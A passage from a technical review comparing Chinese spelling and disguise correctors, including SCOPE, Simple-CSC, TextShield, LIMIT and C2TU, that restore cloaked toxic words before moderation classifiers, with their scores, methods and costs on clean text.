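Requiring an exact match with the original post can be too strict, because people had already disguised some words in the originals. One post in ToxiCloakCN calls somebody a 喃蛮, a respelling of 南蛮 (*nánmán*, "southern barbarian"), an old insult for people from the south. JioNLP turned it into 喃满. C2TU restored the standard spelling, 南蛮, and the scoring counted this as an error because the original post had 喃蛮.

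Another example contains 女拳 (*nǚquán*, "women's fist"), a mocking pun on 女权 (*nǚquán*, "women's rights"). JioNLP replaced the pun with 女权, an ordinary, correctly spelled word. To score a point, a corrector would have to change 女权 back into the pun, which no spelling corrector should do.

In a COLDataset post about emotional abuse, JioNLP changed 女生 ("girls") to 女省, which means nothing. C2TU produced 女性 ("women"). This also counts as a failure, though it would make little difference to a classifier.

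To allow for such cases, Ma and colleagues asked three people to judge the output for 200 ToxiCloakCN samples. At least two of the three found no remaining cloak in 77% of Simple-CSC's outputs and 89% of C2TU's. The 77% is much higher than an F1 of 41%, but if the sample resembled the whole collection, more than half of the texts had no cloak to begin with. The judges were also asked only whether a cloak remained, so damage to other words did not count against a corrector.

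### How far the two tests are comparable

SCOPE's 84.3% on typos and 6.33% on cloaks are both sentence-level correction F1, but they rely on different definitions of precision. The SIGHAN scoring lowers precision when a corrector wrongly changes a sentence that contains a typo. Ma and colleagues lower it only when a corrector alters a sentence that was already right. Every sentence in the 2013 set contains an error, so under their rule SCOPE's precision there would be 100% instead of 86.3%, and its F1 would be about 90% instead of 84.3%. Scoring both by the same rule would therefore widen the gap between typos and cloaks.

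The SIGHAN test is also easier for SCOPE because it trained on similar essays containing many of the same errors. Ma and colleagues trained their own version of SCOPE, following the original procedure, and it had a character-level correction F1 of 78.1% on spelling-correction data. The original paper reports 91.7% on the 2015 set, but it may have used a different scoring program or different sentences, so it is unclear whether their version was weaker.

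Simple-CSC gives a closer comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested it on ordinary typos in social media posts, where it had a sentence-level correction F1 of 63.2%. Ma and colleagues tested it with the same language model, the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2, and it scored 57.4% on COLDataset and 41.3% on ToxiCloakCN. The loss of 6 to 22 percentage points is far smaller than SCOPE's, but it is uncertain because the collections differ in subject and in the share of sentences with an error, and because more lenient scoring raised the two lower figures.

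### Word error rates on real posts

JioNLP's disguises all substitute one character for another. The TextShield study tested correctors on a wider range, including inserted letters, pinyin spellings and split characters. It measured their output by word error rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference text, divided by the length of the reference. If a ten-word text has two wrong words, its rate is 0.2. If a corrector repairs one of them but spoils two correct words, the rate rises to 0.3.

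Li and colleagues compared three correctors: Pycorrector in its n-gram mode, Baidu's commercial TextCorrector, and their own translation model, trained on pairs of disguised and original texts. They generated the machine-made test pairs by adversarial attack and held them back from training. For the test on real posts, they collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic texts from social media and restored the disguised words by hand to make the reference.

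| Corrector | Machine-made, abuse | Machine-made, pornography | Real posts, abuse | Real posts, pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.292 | 0.337 |
| Pycorrector | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.349 |
| Baidu TextCorrector | 0.181 | 0.173 | 0.291 | 0.304 |
| TextShield's translation model | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.122 | 0.197 |

In all four tests, Pycorrector's output was further from the original text than its input was, so it must have introduced more errors than it removed. This fits its tendency to alter rare but correct text.

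Pycorrector's results were slightly more mixed on two other measures. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short sequences of words match the reference. On the real pornographic posts, Pycorrector raised BLEU from 0.478 to 0.563, so it did repair something. But the text's similarity in meaning to the reference, as measured by a Baidu model, fell from 0.866 to 0.840. On the abusive posts, BLEU hardly changed and the similarity fell from 0.878 to 0.858.

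Baidu's corrector did somewhat better. It lowered the word error rate by 9% and 13% on the machine-made texts and by 10% on the real pornographic posts. On the real abusive posts it barely changed the rate, from 0.292 to 0.291.

The translation model lowered the rate by more than 70% on the machine-made texts, but this test favoured it because the same process had generated the training and test pairs. On real posts that people had disguised, it still lowered the rate by 58% for abuse and 42% for pornography. Both reductions were much larger than those of the general-purpose correctors.

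The study does not compare deliberate substitutions with typos. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary tools fail because people's disguises defeat them as they defeat classifiers, and they take Pycorrector's higher error rate as confirmation. The higher rate shows that Pycorrector made the text worse, but not that deliberate disguise was the reason. To learn that, they would have had to run Pycorrector on posts from the same sites with accidental errors.

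### Why cloaks might be harder than typos

Only one of the proposed explanations is supported by a controlled experiment. Ma and colleagues trained SCOPE further on toxic posts, and its sentence-level correction F1 on ToxiCloakCN rose from 6.33% to 26.99%. The network was the same before and after, so the gain comes from the additional training.

It is less clear what SCOPE learned from this training. Ma and colleagues used 2,790 posts from a Chinese hate speech collection, removed any that appeared in their COLDataset test, and kept only posts containing a word from either of the two toxic-word lists. They then used JioNLP to disguise the listed words. The training therefore combined informal writing, toxic vocabulary and the kinds of substitution JioNLP makes, which also appeared in the test. Separating their effects would take further training runs, for example on toxic posts with ordinary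 typos or on essays in which JioNLP had replaced harmless words.

Ma and colleagues attribute SCOPE's low score to the difference between ordinary correction data and toxic writing. They also say the fine-tuned version memorised fixed pairs of cloaks and originals instead of learning a general skill. This is plausible, because Wu and colleagues found that a BERT corrector handles typo pairs from its training far better than new ones. But it remains a conjecture, because Ma and colleagues do not score familiar and unfamiliar cloaks separately.

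Formal training text may explain part of SCOPE's fall to 6.33%. ReaLiSe, another corrector trained on SIGHAN data, lost 28 points of F1 when Zhou and colleagues moved it from learners' essays to social media posts. Those posts contained ordinary typos, so an unfamiliar style of writing can greatly reduce a corrector's performance on its own. SCOPE's fall was much larger, so there may be other causes too.

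A corrector that multiplies a language model's probability by a similarity score will leave a disguised insult unchanged if the model assigns the insult too low a probability. The clearest evidence of this comes from the TextShield study, in which Li and colleagues found that Pycorrector and Baidu's tool had treated some genuine toxic words in undisguised text as misspellings and replaced them. Such correctors are unlikely to restore insults that have been disguised.

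The difference between the two collections also suggests that toxic words are harder to restore. Simple-CSC restored about 54% of the cloaked characters in COLDataset and about 30% in ToxiCloakCN. The COLDataset keywords include harmless words such as 女生 ("girls"), to which a language model assigns a high probability, while the ToxiCloakCN list consists of toxic words. The number of errors alone doesn't explain the lower score on ToxiCloakCN, where 2.6% of characters are cloaked, compared with 6.3% in COLDataset. But nobody has compared toxic and harmless words within one collection.

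Ma and colleagues make the related argument that language models have limited knowledge of cloaked toxicity. C2TU did better than Simple-CSC even with a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2. Its list of toxic words probably explains much of the improvement, although the two methods also choose and score replacements differently.

Some cloaks have become ordinary phrases. 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") is so common as an insult that, according to Ma and colleagues, people on social media use it more often than 垃圾 ("rubbish"). A language model trained on many such posts will assign 辣鸡 a high probability in an insulting sentence, so a corrector that relies on the model will have no basis for changing it. The published toxic-word list for ToxiCN contained many cloaks of this kind, which Ma and colleagues had to convert back by hand. This shows that the spellings are well established, but not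 how often correctors miss them, because neither study compares popular cloaks with newly invented ones.

Some attackers choose the character that most damages a classifier's prediction, which might make their substitutions harder to correct. Such targeting cannot explain the low scores on ToxiCloakCN or COLDataset, because JioNLP replaces words without consulting a classifier. It could matter in the machine-made TextShield texts, which came from an attack of this kind. Yet Baidu's corrector helped more on those texts than on the real posts, whose writers may never have seen a classifier's confidence score. That comparison is weak evidence, because the real posts were also further from their references to begin with and contained a different mixture of disguises. A direct test would make two versions of the same posts, one with random substitutions and one with attacker-chosen substitutions,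 and run the same corrector on both.

Deliberate substitutions can also be harder to correct because they often replace adjacent characters and can put several errors in one text. Li and colleagues state in the SCOPE paper that BERT-based correctors do poorly on texts with several errors, and SCOPE's second round of correction is meant to reduce this weakness.

A corrector that can only swap characters also cannot undo the insertions and pinyin spellings that real users favour. TextShield's translation model, which was trained on disguised text and can change a text's length, repaired more than 60% of the insertions. However, it repaired fewer than 20% of the similar-sounding substitutions in the abusive posts and fewer than 30% in the pornographic ones, although these are the disguises that most resemble typos.

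## How are correctors built for deliberate substitutions?

To undo deliberate substitutions, developers can train a corrector on many examples of disguised text or give it a list of the words that people disguise. TextShield's translation model and two newer correctors, PROTECT and LIMIT, learn from examples. C2TU needs no training, but it can only restore words on its list.

### Translating disguised text: TextShield

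TextShield handles disguised Chinese as if it were a foreign language and translates it into ordinary Chinese. Li and colleagues built the corrector from two connected networks, as was common in machine translation at the time. The encoder goes through the disguised text and produces a vector for each character that also reflects the characters around it. The decoder then writes the corrected text one character at a time. Before each character it gives every input position a weight and mixes the encoder's vectors in those proportions, a step known as attention:

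mix for output position i = sum over j of (weight of input position j) × (vector of input position j)

The decoder chooses each character from this mix and from what it has already written, so

P(output | input) = product over i of P(character i | characters already written, mix i)

One of their examples is 洁身自好远离堵搏, "keep your nose clean, keep away from gambling", in which 赌博 (gambling) is written as 堵搏. When the decoder reaches this word, it has already written "keep away from", and attention can put most of the weight on 堵. If the training pairs contained many cases of 堵 standing for 赌, the decoder writes 赌, which makes 博 an easy choice for the next character. The program keeps several partial outputs as it goes (beam search) and returns the most probable text it finds.

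The decoder stops when it produces an end marker, so the output can be shorter or longer than the input. This lets the model delete the *t* from 没t有 or turn "du bo" into 赌博.

Most characters in a disguised post are still right, so the model mainly has to copy. To make copying easier, Li and colleagues added a shortcut that carries information past some of the network's layers. The encoder and decoder also share one table of character vectors, since the input and output are both Chinese.

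### Two million pairs from one attack program

Training adjusts the model to make the original text as probable as possible given the disguised one. With D as the set of training pairs, the quantity to reduce is

L = −(1/|D|) × sum over pairs of log P(original | disguised)

The model needs many pairs of disguised and original text, and collecting real disguised posts and restoring them by hand is slow. Li and colleagues therefore ran their attack program on ordinary text and paired each result with its original. They made 2 million pairs for abuse detection and 2 million for pornography detection. Half of each set came from short film reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site, and half from the posts they had collected for the classifiers. Each of those collections has only 20,000 posts, so an average post must have yielded dozens of disguised versions.

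The program made all six kinds of change that Li and colleagues had identified, in 15 variants, including five ways of writing a word in pinyin. The attacks used to test the finished system are of the same six kinds, so the machine-made tests contain only kinds of disguise that the model trained on. If Li and colleagues divided the pairs at random, different versions of the same post could also have ended up in both the training and the test data.

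The model has some advantage even on posts that people disguised themselves, because Li and colleagues chose the six kinds of disguise after studying how users disguise words.

The corrector's design may also explain its weakness with similar-sounding characters. Only the classifier receives information about sound and shape. The translation model uses ordinary character vectors, so it must learn each substitution, such as 涩 for 色, from examples. Inserted letters are easier to correct because the repair is nearly always to delete them.

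### Rewriting the sentence: PROTECT and LIMIT

*Learning from Mistakes* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents LIMIT, a corrector that also writes a new sentence instead of labelling the old one. LIMIT follows PROTECT, which much the same team published in 2024 to correct pinyin spellings, abbreviated pinyin and split characters. LIMIT also handles insertions, deletions, reversed characters and Unicode changes, which usually means lookalike symbols from other parts of the Unicode character set.

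LIMIT starts from T5, a network already trained to turn one text into another. Like TextShield's model, it has an encoder and a decoder. Feng and colleagues disguised 300,000 texts from Chinese Wikipedia and trained T5 further to recover the originals. A disguised text can have a different number of characters from its original.

They wanted to reduce a problem known as exposure bias. In TextShield's training, the decoder always receives the correct earlier characters when it predicts the next one. In use, it receives its own earlier output, which may be wrong, and one bad choice can lead to others. Feng and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any difference between the training data and the text a corrector meets in practice. Their remedy is to train LIMIT on its own wrong outputs:

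1. LIMIT corrects a disguised sentence, and a form of beam search that favours variety keeps the 12 best versions.
2. The training program scores each version by BLEU and by its similarity to the original sentence.
3. It ranks the versions and forms pairs of a better and a worse one.
4. Training adjusts the network until the better version in each pair is closer to the input than the worse one.

Given the input 远离du博, for "keep away from gambling", LIMIT might produce the correct 远离赌博 and the incorrect 远离读博, "keep away from doing a doctorate". 读博 (*dúbó*) sounds the same as 赌博 (*dǔbó*) apart from the tone, and the incorrect sentence is also valid Chinese. This wrong answer is more useful than one with a random character because it is a mistake the corrector would really make.

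A ranking loss for such a pair has the form

L(rank) = max(0, γ + sim(input, worse version) − sim(input, better version))

Here sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and γ is a margin, which Feng and colleagues set at 0.01. If the similarities are 0.80 for the worse version and 0.85 for the better one, the loss is zero. If they are 0.80 and 0.79, the loss is 0.02 and training corrects the order. (The figures are illustrative.)

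LIMIT adds this to a second loss that compares whole sentences:

L(contrast) = −log [ exp(sim(input, original)/τ) / sum over alternatives of exp(sim(input, alternative)/τ) ]

This loss term moves the vector for a disguised sentence towards the vector for its original and away from the vectors for other sentences. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates close alternatives.

Training LIMIT on its own outputs gives it realistic wrong answers to learn from, which addresses exposure bias in the narrow sense. But a program still generates the disguised inputs, so this training may not prepare the model for disguises outside the program's range.

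### The decoding rule and the weight alpha

LIMIT also changes how the decoder chooses its output. Ordinarily a decoder looks for the text with the highest probability, which can lead to over-correction. Feng and colleagues add a reward for staying close to the input:

score(output) = sum over t of [ log P(character t | characters already written, input) + α × sim(character t, input) ]

The weight α sets how much the similarity counts. In the gambling example, suppose the model gives 读 ("study") a probability of 0.5 and 赌 ("gamble") one of 0.4, and that their similarities to the whole input are 0.3 and 0.8. These are illustrative figures. With α at 0.5,

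- 读 scores log 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ −0.54
- 赌 scores log 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ −0.52

The decoder picks 赌, although 读 was more probable. With α at 0 it would have picked 读.

Simple-CSC's similarity table and faithfulness reward do a similar job, but they compare individual characters by sound and shape, while LIMIT compares vectors, which may reflect meaning. Rewarding closeness to the input could also encourage the decoder to leave the disguise in place, because the input still contains it. The contrastive loss probably limits this by making a disguised sentence resemble its original.

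Feng and colleagues tried values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.5 worked best on Hybrid, a test set with a mixture of disguises. At that setting, LIMIT's F1 was 81.2%, compared with 79.3% when they replaced the ranking loss with a standard contrastive loss.

On this set, the decoding rule helped more than training on wrong outputs. A model with ordinary fine-tuning alone scored 75.2%. Training it on its own wrong outputs raised the score to 75.6%, and the decoding rule raised it to 81.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning alone already beat fine-tuned PROTECT, which scored 71.2%, so part of LIMIT's lead comes from its starting model and training text.

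### Results on five kinds of test

Feng and colleagues used four test sets from the PROTECT work and made a fifth, Hybrid-v2, by adding further changes to the mixed set. The table gives correction F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs. ATINTER is a rewriting module designed to defend classifiers, and few-shot PROTECT is a version trained on only a few examples.

| Test set | BERT | ATINTER | PROTECT, few-shot | PROTECT, fine-tuned | LIMIT |
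|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pinyin | 33.0 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| Abbreviated pinyin | 43.0 | 35.6 | 45.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Split characters | 54.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Hybrid | 28.3 | 41.3 | 47.4 | 71.2 | 81.2 |
| Hybrid-v2 | 15.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 59.6 | 66.8 |

LIMIT's advantage over fine-tuned PROTECT is small for full pinyin and split characters and largest on Hybrid. Their precision on Hybrid is almost the same, at 91.6% and 90.4%, but recall calculated from the F1 scores is about 73% for LIMIT and about 59% for PROTECT. LIMIT does better there mainly because it finds more of the substitutions.

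BERT's scores are surprisingly high, since it outputs one character for each input character and so should be unable to shorten a text. The developers may have let it output blanks, or the sets may also contain errors that don't change the text's length. PLOME, another one-to-one corrector, scores 3.2% on split characters, which is closer to what this limit would suggest. Feng and colleagues report no score for PLOME or ReLM on Hybrid-v2 and say that neither can handle its errors.

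GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chat model, scored between 1.2% and 22.1% after seeing ten examples. Other large language models may score differently.

Abbreviated pinyin is the hardest single disguise for LIMIT. The writer keeps only the first letter of each syllable, so *db* can stand for 赌博 (*dǔbó*, "gambling"), 代表 (*dàibiǎo*, "represent") or 对比 (*duìbǐ*, "compare"), and only the rest of the sentence shows which is meant. LIMIT found more of these disguises than fine-tuned PROTECT but corrected them with lower precision, 69.8% against 84.8%.

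Feng and colleagues also counted over-corrections and under-corrections, where a system left an error in place:

| Test set | Plain fine-tuning, over / under | PROTECT, over / under | LIMIT, over / under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pinyin | 151 / 636 | 92 / 423 | 43 / 149 |
| Abbreviated pinyin | 107 / 428 | 22 / 319 | 31 / 310 |
| Split characters | 131 / 286 | 26 / 72 | 24 / 67 |
| Hybrid | 124 / 522 | 48 / 310 | 33 / 134 |

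All three systems missed errors more often than they changed correct text. On Hybrid, LIMIT missed less than half as many errors as PROTECT and made fewer false changes. On abbreviated pinyin, it missed almost as many errors as PROTECT and made more false changes. The model with plain fine-tuning did far worse than PROTECT in these counts, so it is probably not the one that beat PROTECT in the comparison of LIMIT's parts.

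LIMIT's F1 was 14 points lower on Hybrid-v2 than on Hybrid, and fine-tuned PROTECT's was 12 points lower. Feng and colleagues describe none of the five sets as posts that people had disguised to get past a filter, so the scores are better evidence of how well LIMIT undoes known kinds of change than of how it would do on a real site.

### Matching against a list: C2TU

C2TU, developed by Ma and colleagues, starts from a list of toxic words in their standard spelling and a graph that links characters with similar sounds. The list has 387 words for ToxiCloakCN and 115 for COLDataset.

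Every character is a point in the graph, and a program links it to every character that shares at least one of its pinyin readings, ignoring tones. The program also links characters that sound alike in regional accents, whose speakers may not distinguish *n* from *l*, *zh* from *z*, *ch* from *c*, *sh* from *s*, or a final *ng* from a final *n*. It links each character to itself as well, so the method can match a word in which the writer disguised only one character.

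The matching step then goes through the post:

1. Take every run of characters in the post that is no longer than the longest word on the list.
2. Compare it with each listed word of the same length.
3. If every character is linked to the character in the same position of the listed word, record the pair as a candidate.

This produces many false matches. 干净 (*gānjìng*) means "clean", and 杠精 (*gàngjīng*) is an insult for someone who argues for the sake of it, which Ma and colleagues translate as "troll". *Gan* and *gang* differ only in the final *n* or *ng*, so the accent rule links 干 to 杠. 净 and 精 differ only in tone, so the matching step proposes 杠精 wherever somebody writes 干净.

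One-character words cause even more trouble. The list includes 操 (*cào*, "fuck"), which people often disguise as 草 (*cǎo*, "grass"). A one-character word has no neighbouring characters to narrow the match, so every character pronounced *cao* becomes a candidate.

### Letting a language model reject false matches

The filtering step asks a language model whether the sentence is more probable with the listed word than as written:

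difference = log P(sentence as written) − log P(sentence with the listed word)

C2TU replaces the word only if the difference is below zero. Take 房间很干净, "the room is very clean". Replacing the last word gives "the room is very troll". If the log probabilities are −18 and −31, the difference is 13 and "clean" stays. In 他是个干净, "he is a clean", the insult makes a better sentence. With log probabilities of −27 and −19, the difference is −8, and C2TU restores 杠精. (The sentences and figures are illustrative.)

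Ma and colleagues compare whole sentences because a large language model predicts each word from the text before it. In 他是个干净的人, "he is a clean person", the opening 他是个 ("he is a") suits "troll" better than "clean". Only the ending, 的人, shows that "clean" is right. Ma and colleagues show that comparing whole sentences takes the ending into account. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(word | text before and after) = P(whole sentence) / P(text before and after)

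The denominator is the same for the written word and the listed word, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of the two sentence probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference above.

A version of C2TU can use BERT, which already predicts a hidden character from both sides. It hides the characters of the word one at a time and averages their log probabilities:

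log P(word) = (1/N) × sum over i of log P(character i | all the other characters)

N is the number of characters in the word. The BERT version is faster but less accurate, with a sentence-level correction F1 of 58.5% on ToxiCloakCN, compared with 70.0% for the version that uses the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model.

If a post has several candidates, C2TU makes the replacement with the largest gain, then recalculates the others. Restoring one insult can make the next more probable, because the sentence now contains more of its original context. C2TU did worse when Ma and colleagues had it replace all the promising candidates in one round, and also when it used only the text before each word.

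C2TU uses the language model only to score sentences, not to write them. In the speed tests, it was faster than Simple-CSC with the same language model. It needs more computation as the number of candidates grows, because it scores the remaining ones again after each replacement.

### Matching with and without the filter

Ma and colleagues also ran the matching step alone, replacing every candidate with the listed word. The table compares this with the full method using Baichuan2 as the filter. Precision and recall are for correcting single characters.

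| Collection | Method | Precision | Recall | Correct characters changed, per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN | Matching alone | 9.74% | 77.83% | 18.74 |
| ToxiCloakCN | Matching and filtering | 90.41% | 64.13% | 0.18 |
| COLDataset | Matching alone | 85.77% | 89.11% | 0.94 |
| COLDataset | Matching and filtering | 99.70% | 87.66% | 0.02 |

On ToxiCloakCN, matching alone wrongly changed almost one character in five. The filter cut these changes by about 99% but lowered recall by nearly 14 points. The trade is worthwhile for moderation because a false match puts an insult into a harmless post, which an ordinary corrector's mistakes are less likely to do.

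The filter made far less difference on COLDataset, where matching alone was already fairly precise. The COLDataset list is shorter and consists of search keywords, while the ToxiCloakCN list probably contains more words that sound like everyday ones.

Even without the filter, recall on ToxiCloakCN is only 78%. Matching alone changed about 93% of the disguised characters, so it replaced roughly 15% of them with characters from the wrong listed word. Matching by sound can't determine which word the writer meant when two words on the list sound alike.

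### Similar shapes, larger graphs and newer models

Ma and colleagues tested whether the method depends on sound by replacing the graph with one that links characters of similar shape, taken from a public library, and running it on lookalike disguises. C2TU scored 94.9% on sentence-level correction, the BERT version 90.0% and Simple-CSC 67.9%. The published table does not name the measure, but the character-level scores, all above 98%, look like accuracy rather than F1. If the disguises came from the same library as the graph, the graph would have contained every one of them, and a site could not expect such complete coverage.

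The test shows that a developer can replace the graph without retraining anything. A site could presumably also combine sound and shape in one graph, but this would produce more false matches.

The original sound graph covers only the characters in the test collection. Ma and colleagues also built a larger one with 20,992 characters and about 4.5 million links. With the larger graph, sentence-level correction F1 on ToxiCloakCN fell only from 70.0% to 68.4%, because the filter rejects most of the extra matches. Developers therefore don't have to know in advance which characters people will use.

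The choice of language model mattered more, and Baichuan2 unexpectedly did best. Its sentence-level correction F1 was 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.5, 64.3% for LLaMA3-8B and 63.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ma and colleagues conclude that the gain comes more from matching and filtering than from a better language model. The comparison supports their conclusion for small models, since even the weakest scored more than 20 points above Simple-CSC, but Ma and colleagues did not test a large model as the filter.

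### What C2TU cannot do

Ma and colleagues state that C2TU restores disguised forms of known toxic words but does not discover new expressions or fast-changing slang. It also does not cover split characters, emoji or words from other languages that sound like Chinese ones. Because a candidate must have the same length as the listed word, the method cannot handle inserted letters or pinyin spellings either.

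They expect the list to go out of date faster than the graph, since the pronunciation of characters hardly changes while insults do.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that censors could misuse the method. They say they will require users to get permission and will refuse it to government agencies and companies closely tied to governments. They also recommend that a person check every post the system flags.

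### Knowing the disguises or knowing the words

TextShield's corrector and LIMIT need the kinds of disguise to be specified in advance, and C2TU needs a list of the words that may be disguised. If people start disguising a new insult with a homophone, C2TU will miss it until someone adds the insult to the list, which takes no training. TextShield and LIMIT have no list, so they could in principle recover the insult from context. But they may fail if it was rare in their training text, which for LIMIT came from Wikipedia.

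If people instead invent a new kind of disguise for an old insult, such as replacing characters with emoji, TextShield, LIMIT and C2TU may all fail. Adapting TextShield or LIMIT would require writing a program that imitates the disguise, generating new pairs and training again. C2TU could handle the disguise if the new symbols fit its graph and replaced characters one for one. Otherwise it would need a new matching step.

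C2TU has the clearest advantage when a new homophone replaces a listed word, because its graph already contains all the characters with that sound. TextShield's translation model has to learn such pairs from examples, but it is stronger on insertions, which C2TU does not attempt to correct. A site might therefore run a rewriting model first and C2TU on its output, but C2TU would then receive the rewriting model's errors, and none of the three studies tests this combination.

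These results do not show which approach is best overall. Feng and colleagues did not include TextShield's corrector in their comparisons, and Ma and colleagues tested neither it nor LIMIT. The two groups' test sets also differ in the kinds of disguise and in how they were made, so LIMIT's 81.2% on Hybrid and C2TU's 70.0% on ToxiCloakCN cannot be used to rank the two methods.

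## Does correcting the input improve the classifier's decisions?

In the TextShield study, a corrector trained on disguised text greatly improved a classifier's decisions on disguised posts, while two general-purpose correctors hardly changed them. All three correctors also made the abuse classifier somewhat less accurate on undisguised posts. Whether a site gains overall therefore depends on how many of its posts are disguised.

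### Results on posts that people disguised

Li and colleagues fed each corrector's output to two common neural classifiers: TextCNN, which detects informative sequences of two to four characters, and BiLSTM, which processes text in both directions. They trained the classifiers on posts without disguised words, then tested them on the 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts that people had disguised.

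The table gives TextCNN's accuracy in per cent. The clean columns cover text nobody has tampered with, and the disguised columns cover posts with at most one change.

| System | Abuse, clean | Abuse, disguised | Pornography, clean | Pornography, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN alone | 88 | 48.8 | 90 | 49.6 |
| With Pycorrector | 84 | 49.1 | 88 | 50.4 |
| With Baidu's TextCorrector | 85 | 49.8 | 90 | 56.8 |
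| With TextShield's translation model | 87 | 85.7 | 89 | 90.9 |
| With sound and shape information, no corrector | 87 | 71.4 | 89 | 77.7 |
| With the translation model and sound and shape information | 88 | 92.2 | 89 | 94.4 |

Every disguised post in the test was toxic, so accuracy on these posts is the share that the classifier caught. A program that labelled everything toxic would score 100% on them, which is why the clean columns matter.

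The translation model's advantage persisted on heavily disguised posts. Among abusive posts with more than three changes, TextCNN caught 45.8% alone and 83.6% with the translation model. Among abusive posts with at most one change, BiLSTM caught 35.0% alone, 35.6% with either general-purpose corrector, and 80.1% with the translation model.

Some of the improvement doesn't require a corrector. When Li and colleagues gave TextCNN information about each character's sound and shape, it caught 71.4% of the disguised abuse without any change to the text. Combining the same information in a different way raised this to 79.0%. Adding the translation model raised both figures to about 92%.

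A corrector that restores more of the text does not always help the classifier. Baidu's corrector reduced the word error rate of the pornographic posts by 10%. TextCNN's detection rate for posts with at most one change then rose from 49.6% to 56.8%, but BiLSTM's fell from 47.7% to 46.5%. Pycorrector increased the word error rate on the same collection, yet TextCNN's detection rate for posts with more than three changes rose from 39.8% to 44.9%.

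### Why a partial repair can be enough

The classifier has only two labels, so it flags a disguised post when the probability of "toxic" passes one half. It therefore still caught the post about the novelist with one word left uncorrected. Adding the sound and shape information raised that post's probability of being toxic from 74.2% to 98.2%, almost what it had been before the disguise.

This helps explain how TextCNN caught 85.7% of the disguised abuse when the translation model had removed only 58% of the word errors. The novelist example shows that a partial repair can work, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the classifier got partly repaired posts right.

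### The cost on clean text

Pycorrector lowered TextCNN's clean accuracy on abuse by four points, and Baidu's corrector lowered it by three. Li and colleagues attribute both losses to the correctors replacing toxic words as if they were misspellings. The translation model, which had learned to restore such words, lowered accuracy by one point. The test set has about 2,000 posts, so one point is about 20 posts.

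Li and colleagues report that their full system causes a loss of less than 1%. But their figures, rounded to whole points, show losses of 0 to 2 points, depending on the classifier, the task and how the information is combined.

The clean test posts were also easier than ordinary traffic, because annotators had confirmed that none contained a disguised word and Li and colleagues had discarded posts with conflicting labels.

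Correction can even help with text that no researcher has altered, because users have already misspelled some of it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) found this in English in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*. They took 2,380 sentences that Google's Perspective classifier had scored above 0.5 for toxicity and added deliberate misspellings, which lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.33 in the group with the lowest original scores. Their corrector brought the scores back close to the originals, and sometimes slightly above them because it also repaired the users' own misspellings. The TextShield clean test could not show this kind of gain, since it had no disguised words to repair.

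### When correction pays

Let p be the share of posts that are disguised, g the accuracy gained on those posts and c the accuracy lost on the rest. Correction reduces the total number of mistakes if

p × g > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (g + c)

For TextCNN on abuse, using the results for posts with at most one change, the break-even shares are:

- **TextShield's translation model:** 0.01 / (0.369 + 0.01) ≈ 2.6%
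- **Baidu's TextCorrector:** 0.03 / (0.010 + 0.03) = 75%
- **Pycorrector:** 0.04 / (0.003 + 0.04) ≈ 93%

Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts and 1% of them are disguised. With the translation model, the classifier would catch 369 more disguised posts but make 990 more mistakes on the others. If 5% were disguised, it would catch 1,845 more and make 950 more mistakes on the others. Pycorrector would be worth using only on a site where nearly every post was disguised.

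The 2.6% break-even share is approximate because the clean scores are rounded. A one-point loss could be anything from almost zero to two points, which puts the share between 0% and about 5%. Pycorrector's break-even share stays above 85% regardless of rounding.

A more serious problem is that half of the clean test posts were toxic, a far higher share than most sites would see. The loss in real traffic depends on which posts the corrector spoils. Take 100,000 posts again, with 1,000 disguised, 2,000 openly toxic and 97,000 harmless (illustrative figures). A one-point loss on a test set that is half toxic would mean a two-point loss on one half, if all the extra mistakes fell there:

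- If they all fell on toxic posts, the classifier would miss 40 more of the 2,000 openly toxic posts, a small price for catching 369 more disguised ones.
- If they all fell on harmless posts, it would wrongly flag 1,940 more of them, and the site would be better off without the corrector.

Li and colleagues do not say how the translation model's extra mistakes were divided between toxic and harmless posts. For the general-purpose correctors, their explanation suggests that the mistakes were on toxic posts, so the loss would be smaller in real traffic. Even so, in the same example, Pycorrector would make the classifier miss 160 openly toxic posts and catch only 3 more disguised ones.

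The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. If a site considers removing a harmless post worse than missing an insult, correction would be worthwhile only with a higher share of disguised posts.

### Spam and film reviews

A year later, much the same team (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) used Pycorrector again, as the spelling-correction baseline in *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation*. They tested it on two other tasks, finding spam advertisements on the shopping site Taobao and judging whether a film review is positive or negative. For each task they collected 1,000 texts that people had disguised.

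Pycorrector did help on spam and film reviews. TextCNN's accuracy on disguised spam rose from 63.0% to 75.8%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%. Its accuracy on disguised film reviews rose from 66.9% to 73.4% and fell by one point on clean reviews. For correction to raise overall accuracy, more than about 6% of inputs must be disguised for spam and 13% for reviews, compared with 93% for abuse. BiLSTM gained by similar amounts.

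The vocabulary may explain much of the difference. Spam often depends on ordinary phrases, such as 加我微信 ("add my WeChat"), which the TextShield study found disguised as 茄莪薇芯 in an advertisement. A language model assigns such phrases a high probability, unlike many insults, so Pycorrector should be more likely to restore them. But the two studies also differ in their posts and training data, and perhaps in the version of Pycorrector. Nobody has run the same corrector on spam and abuse under the same conditions.

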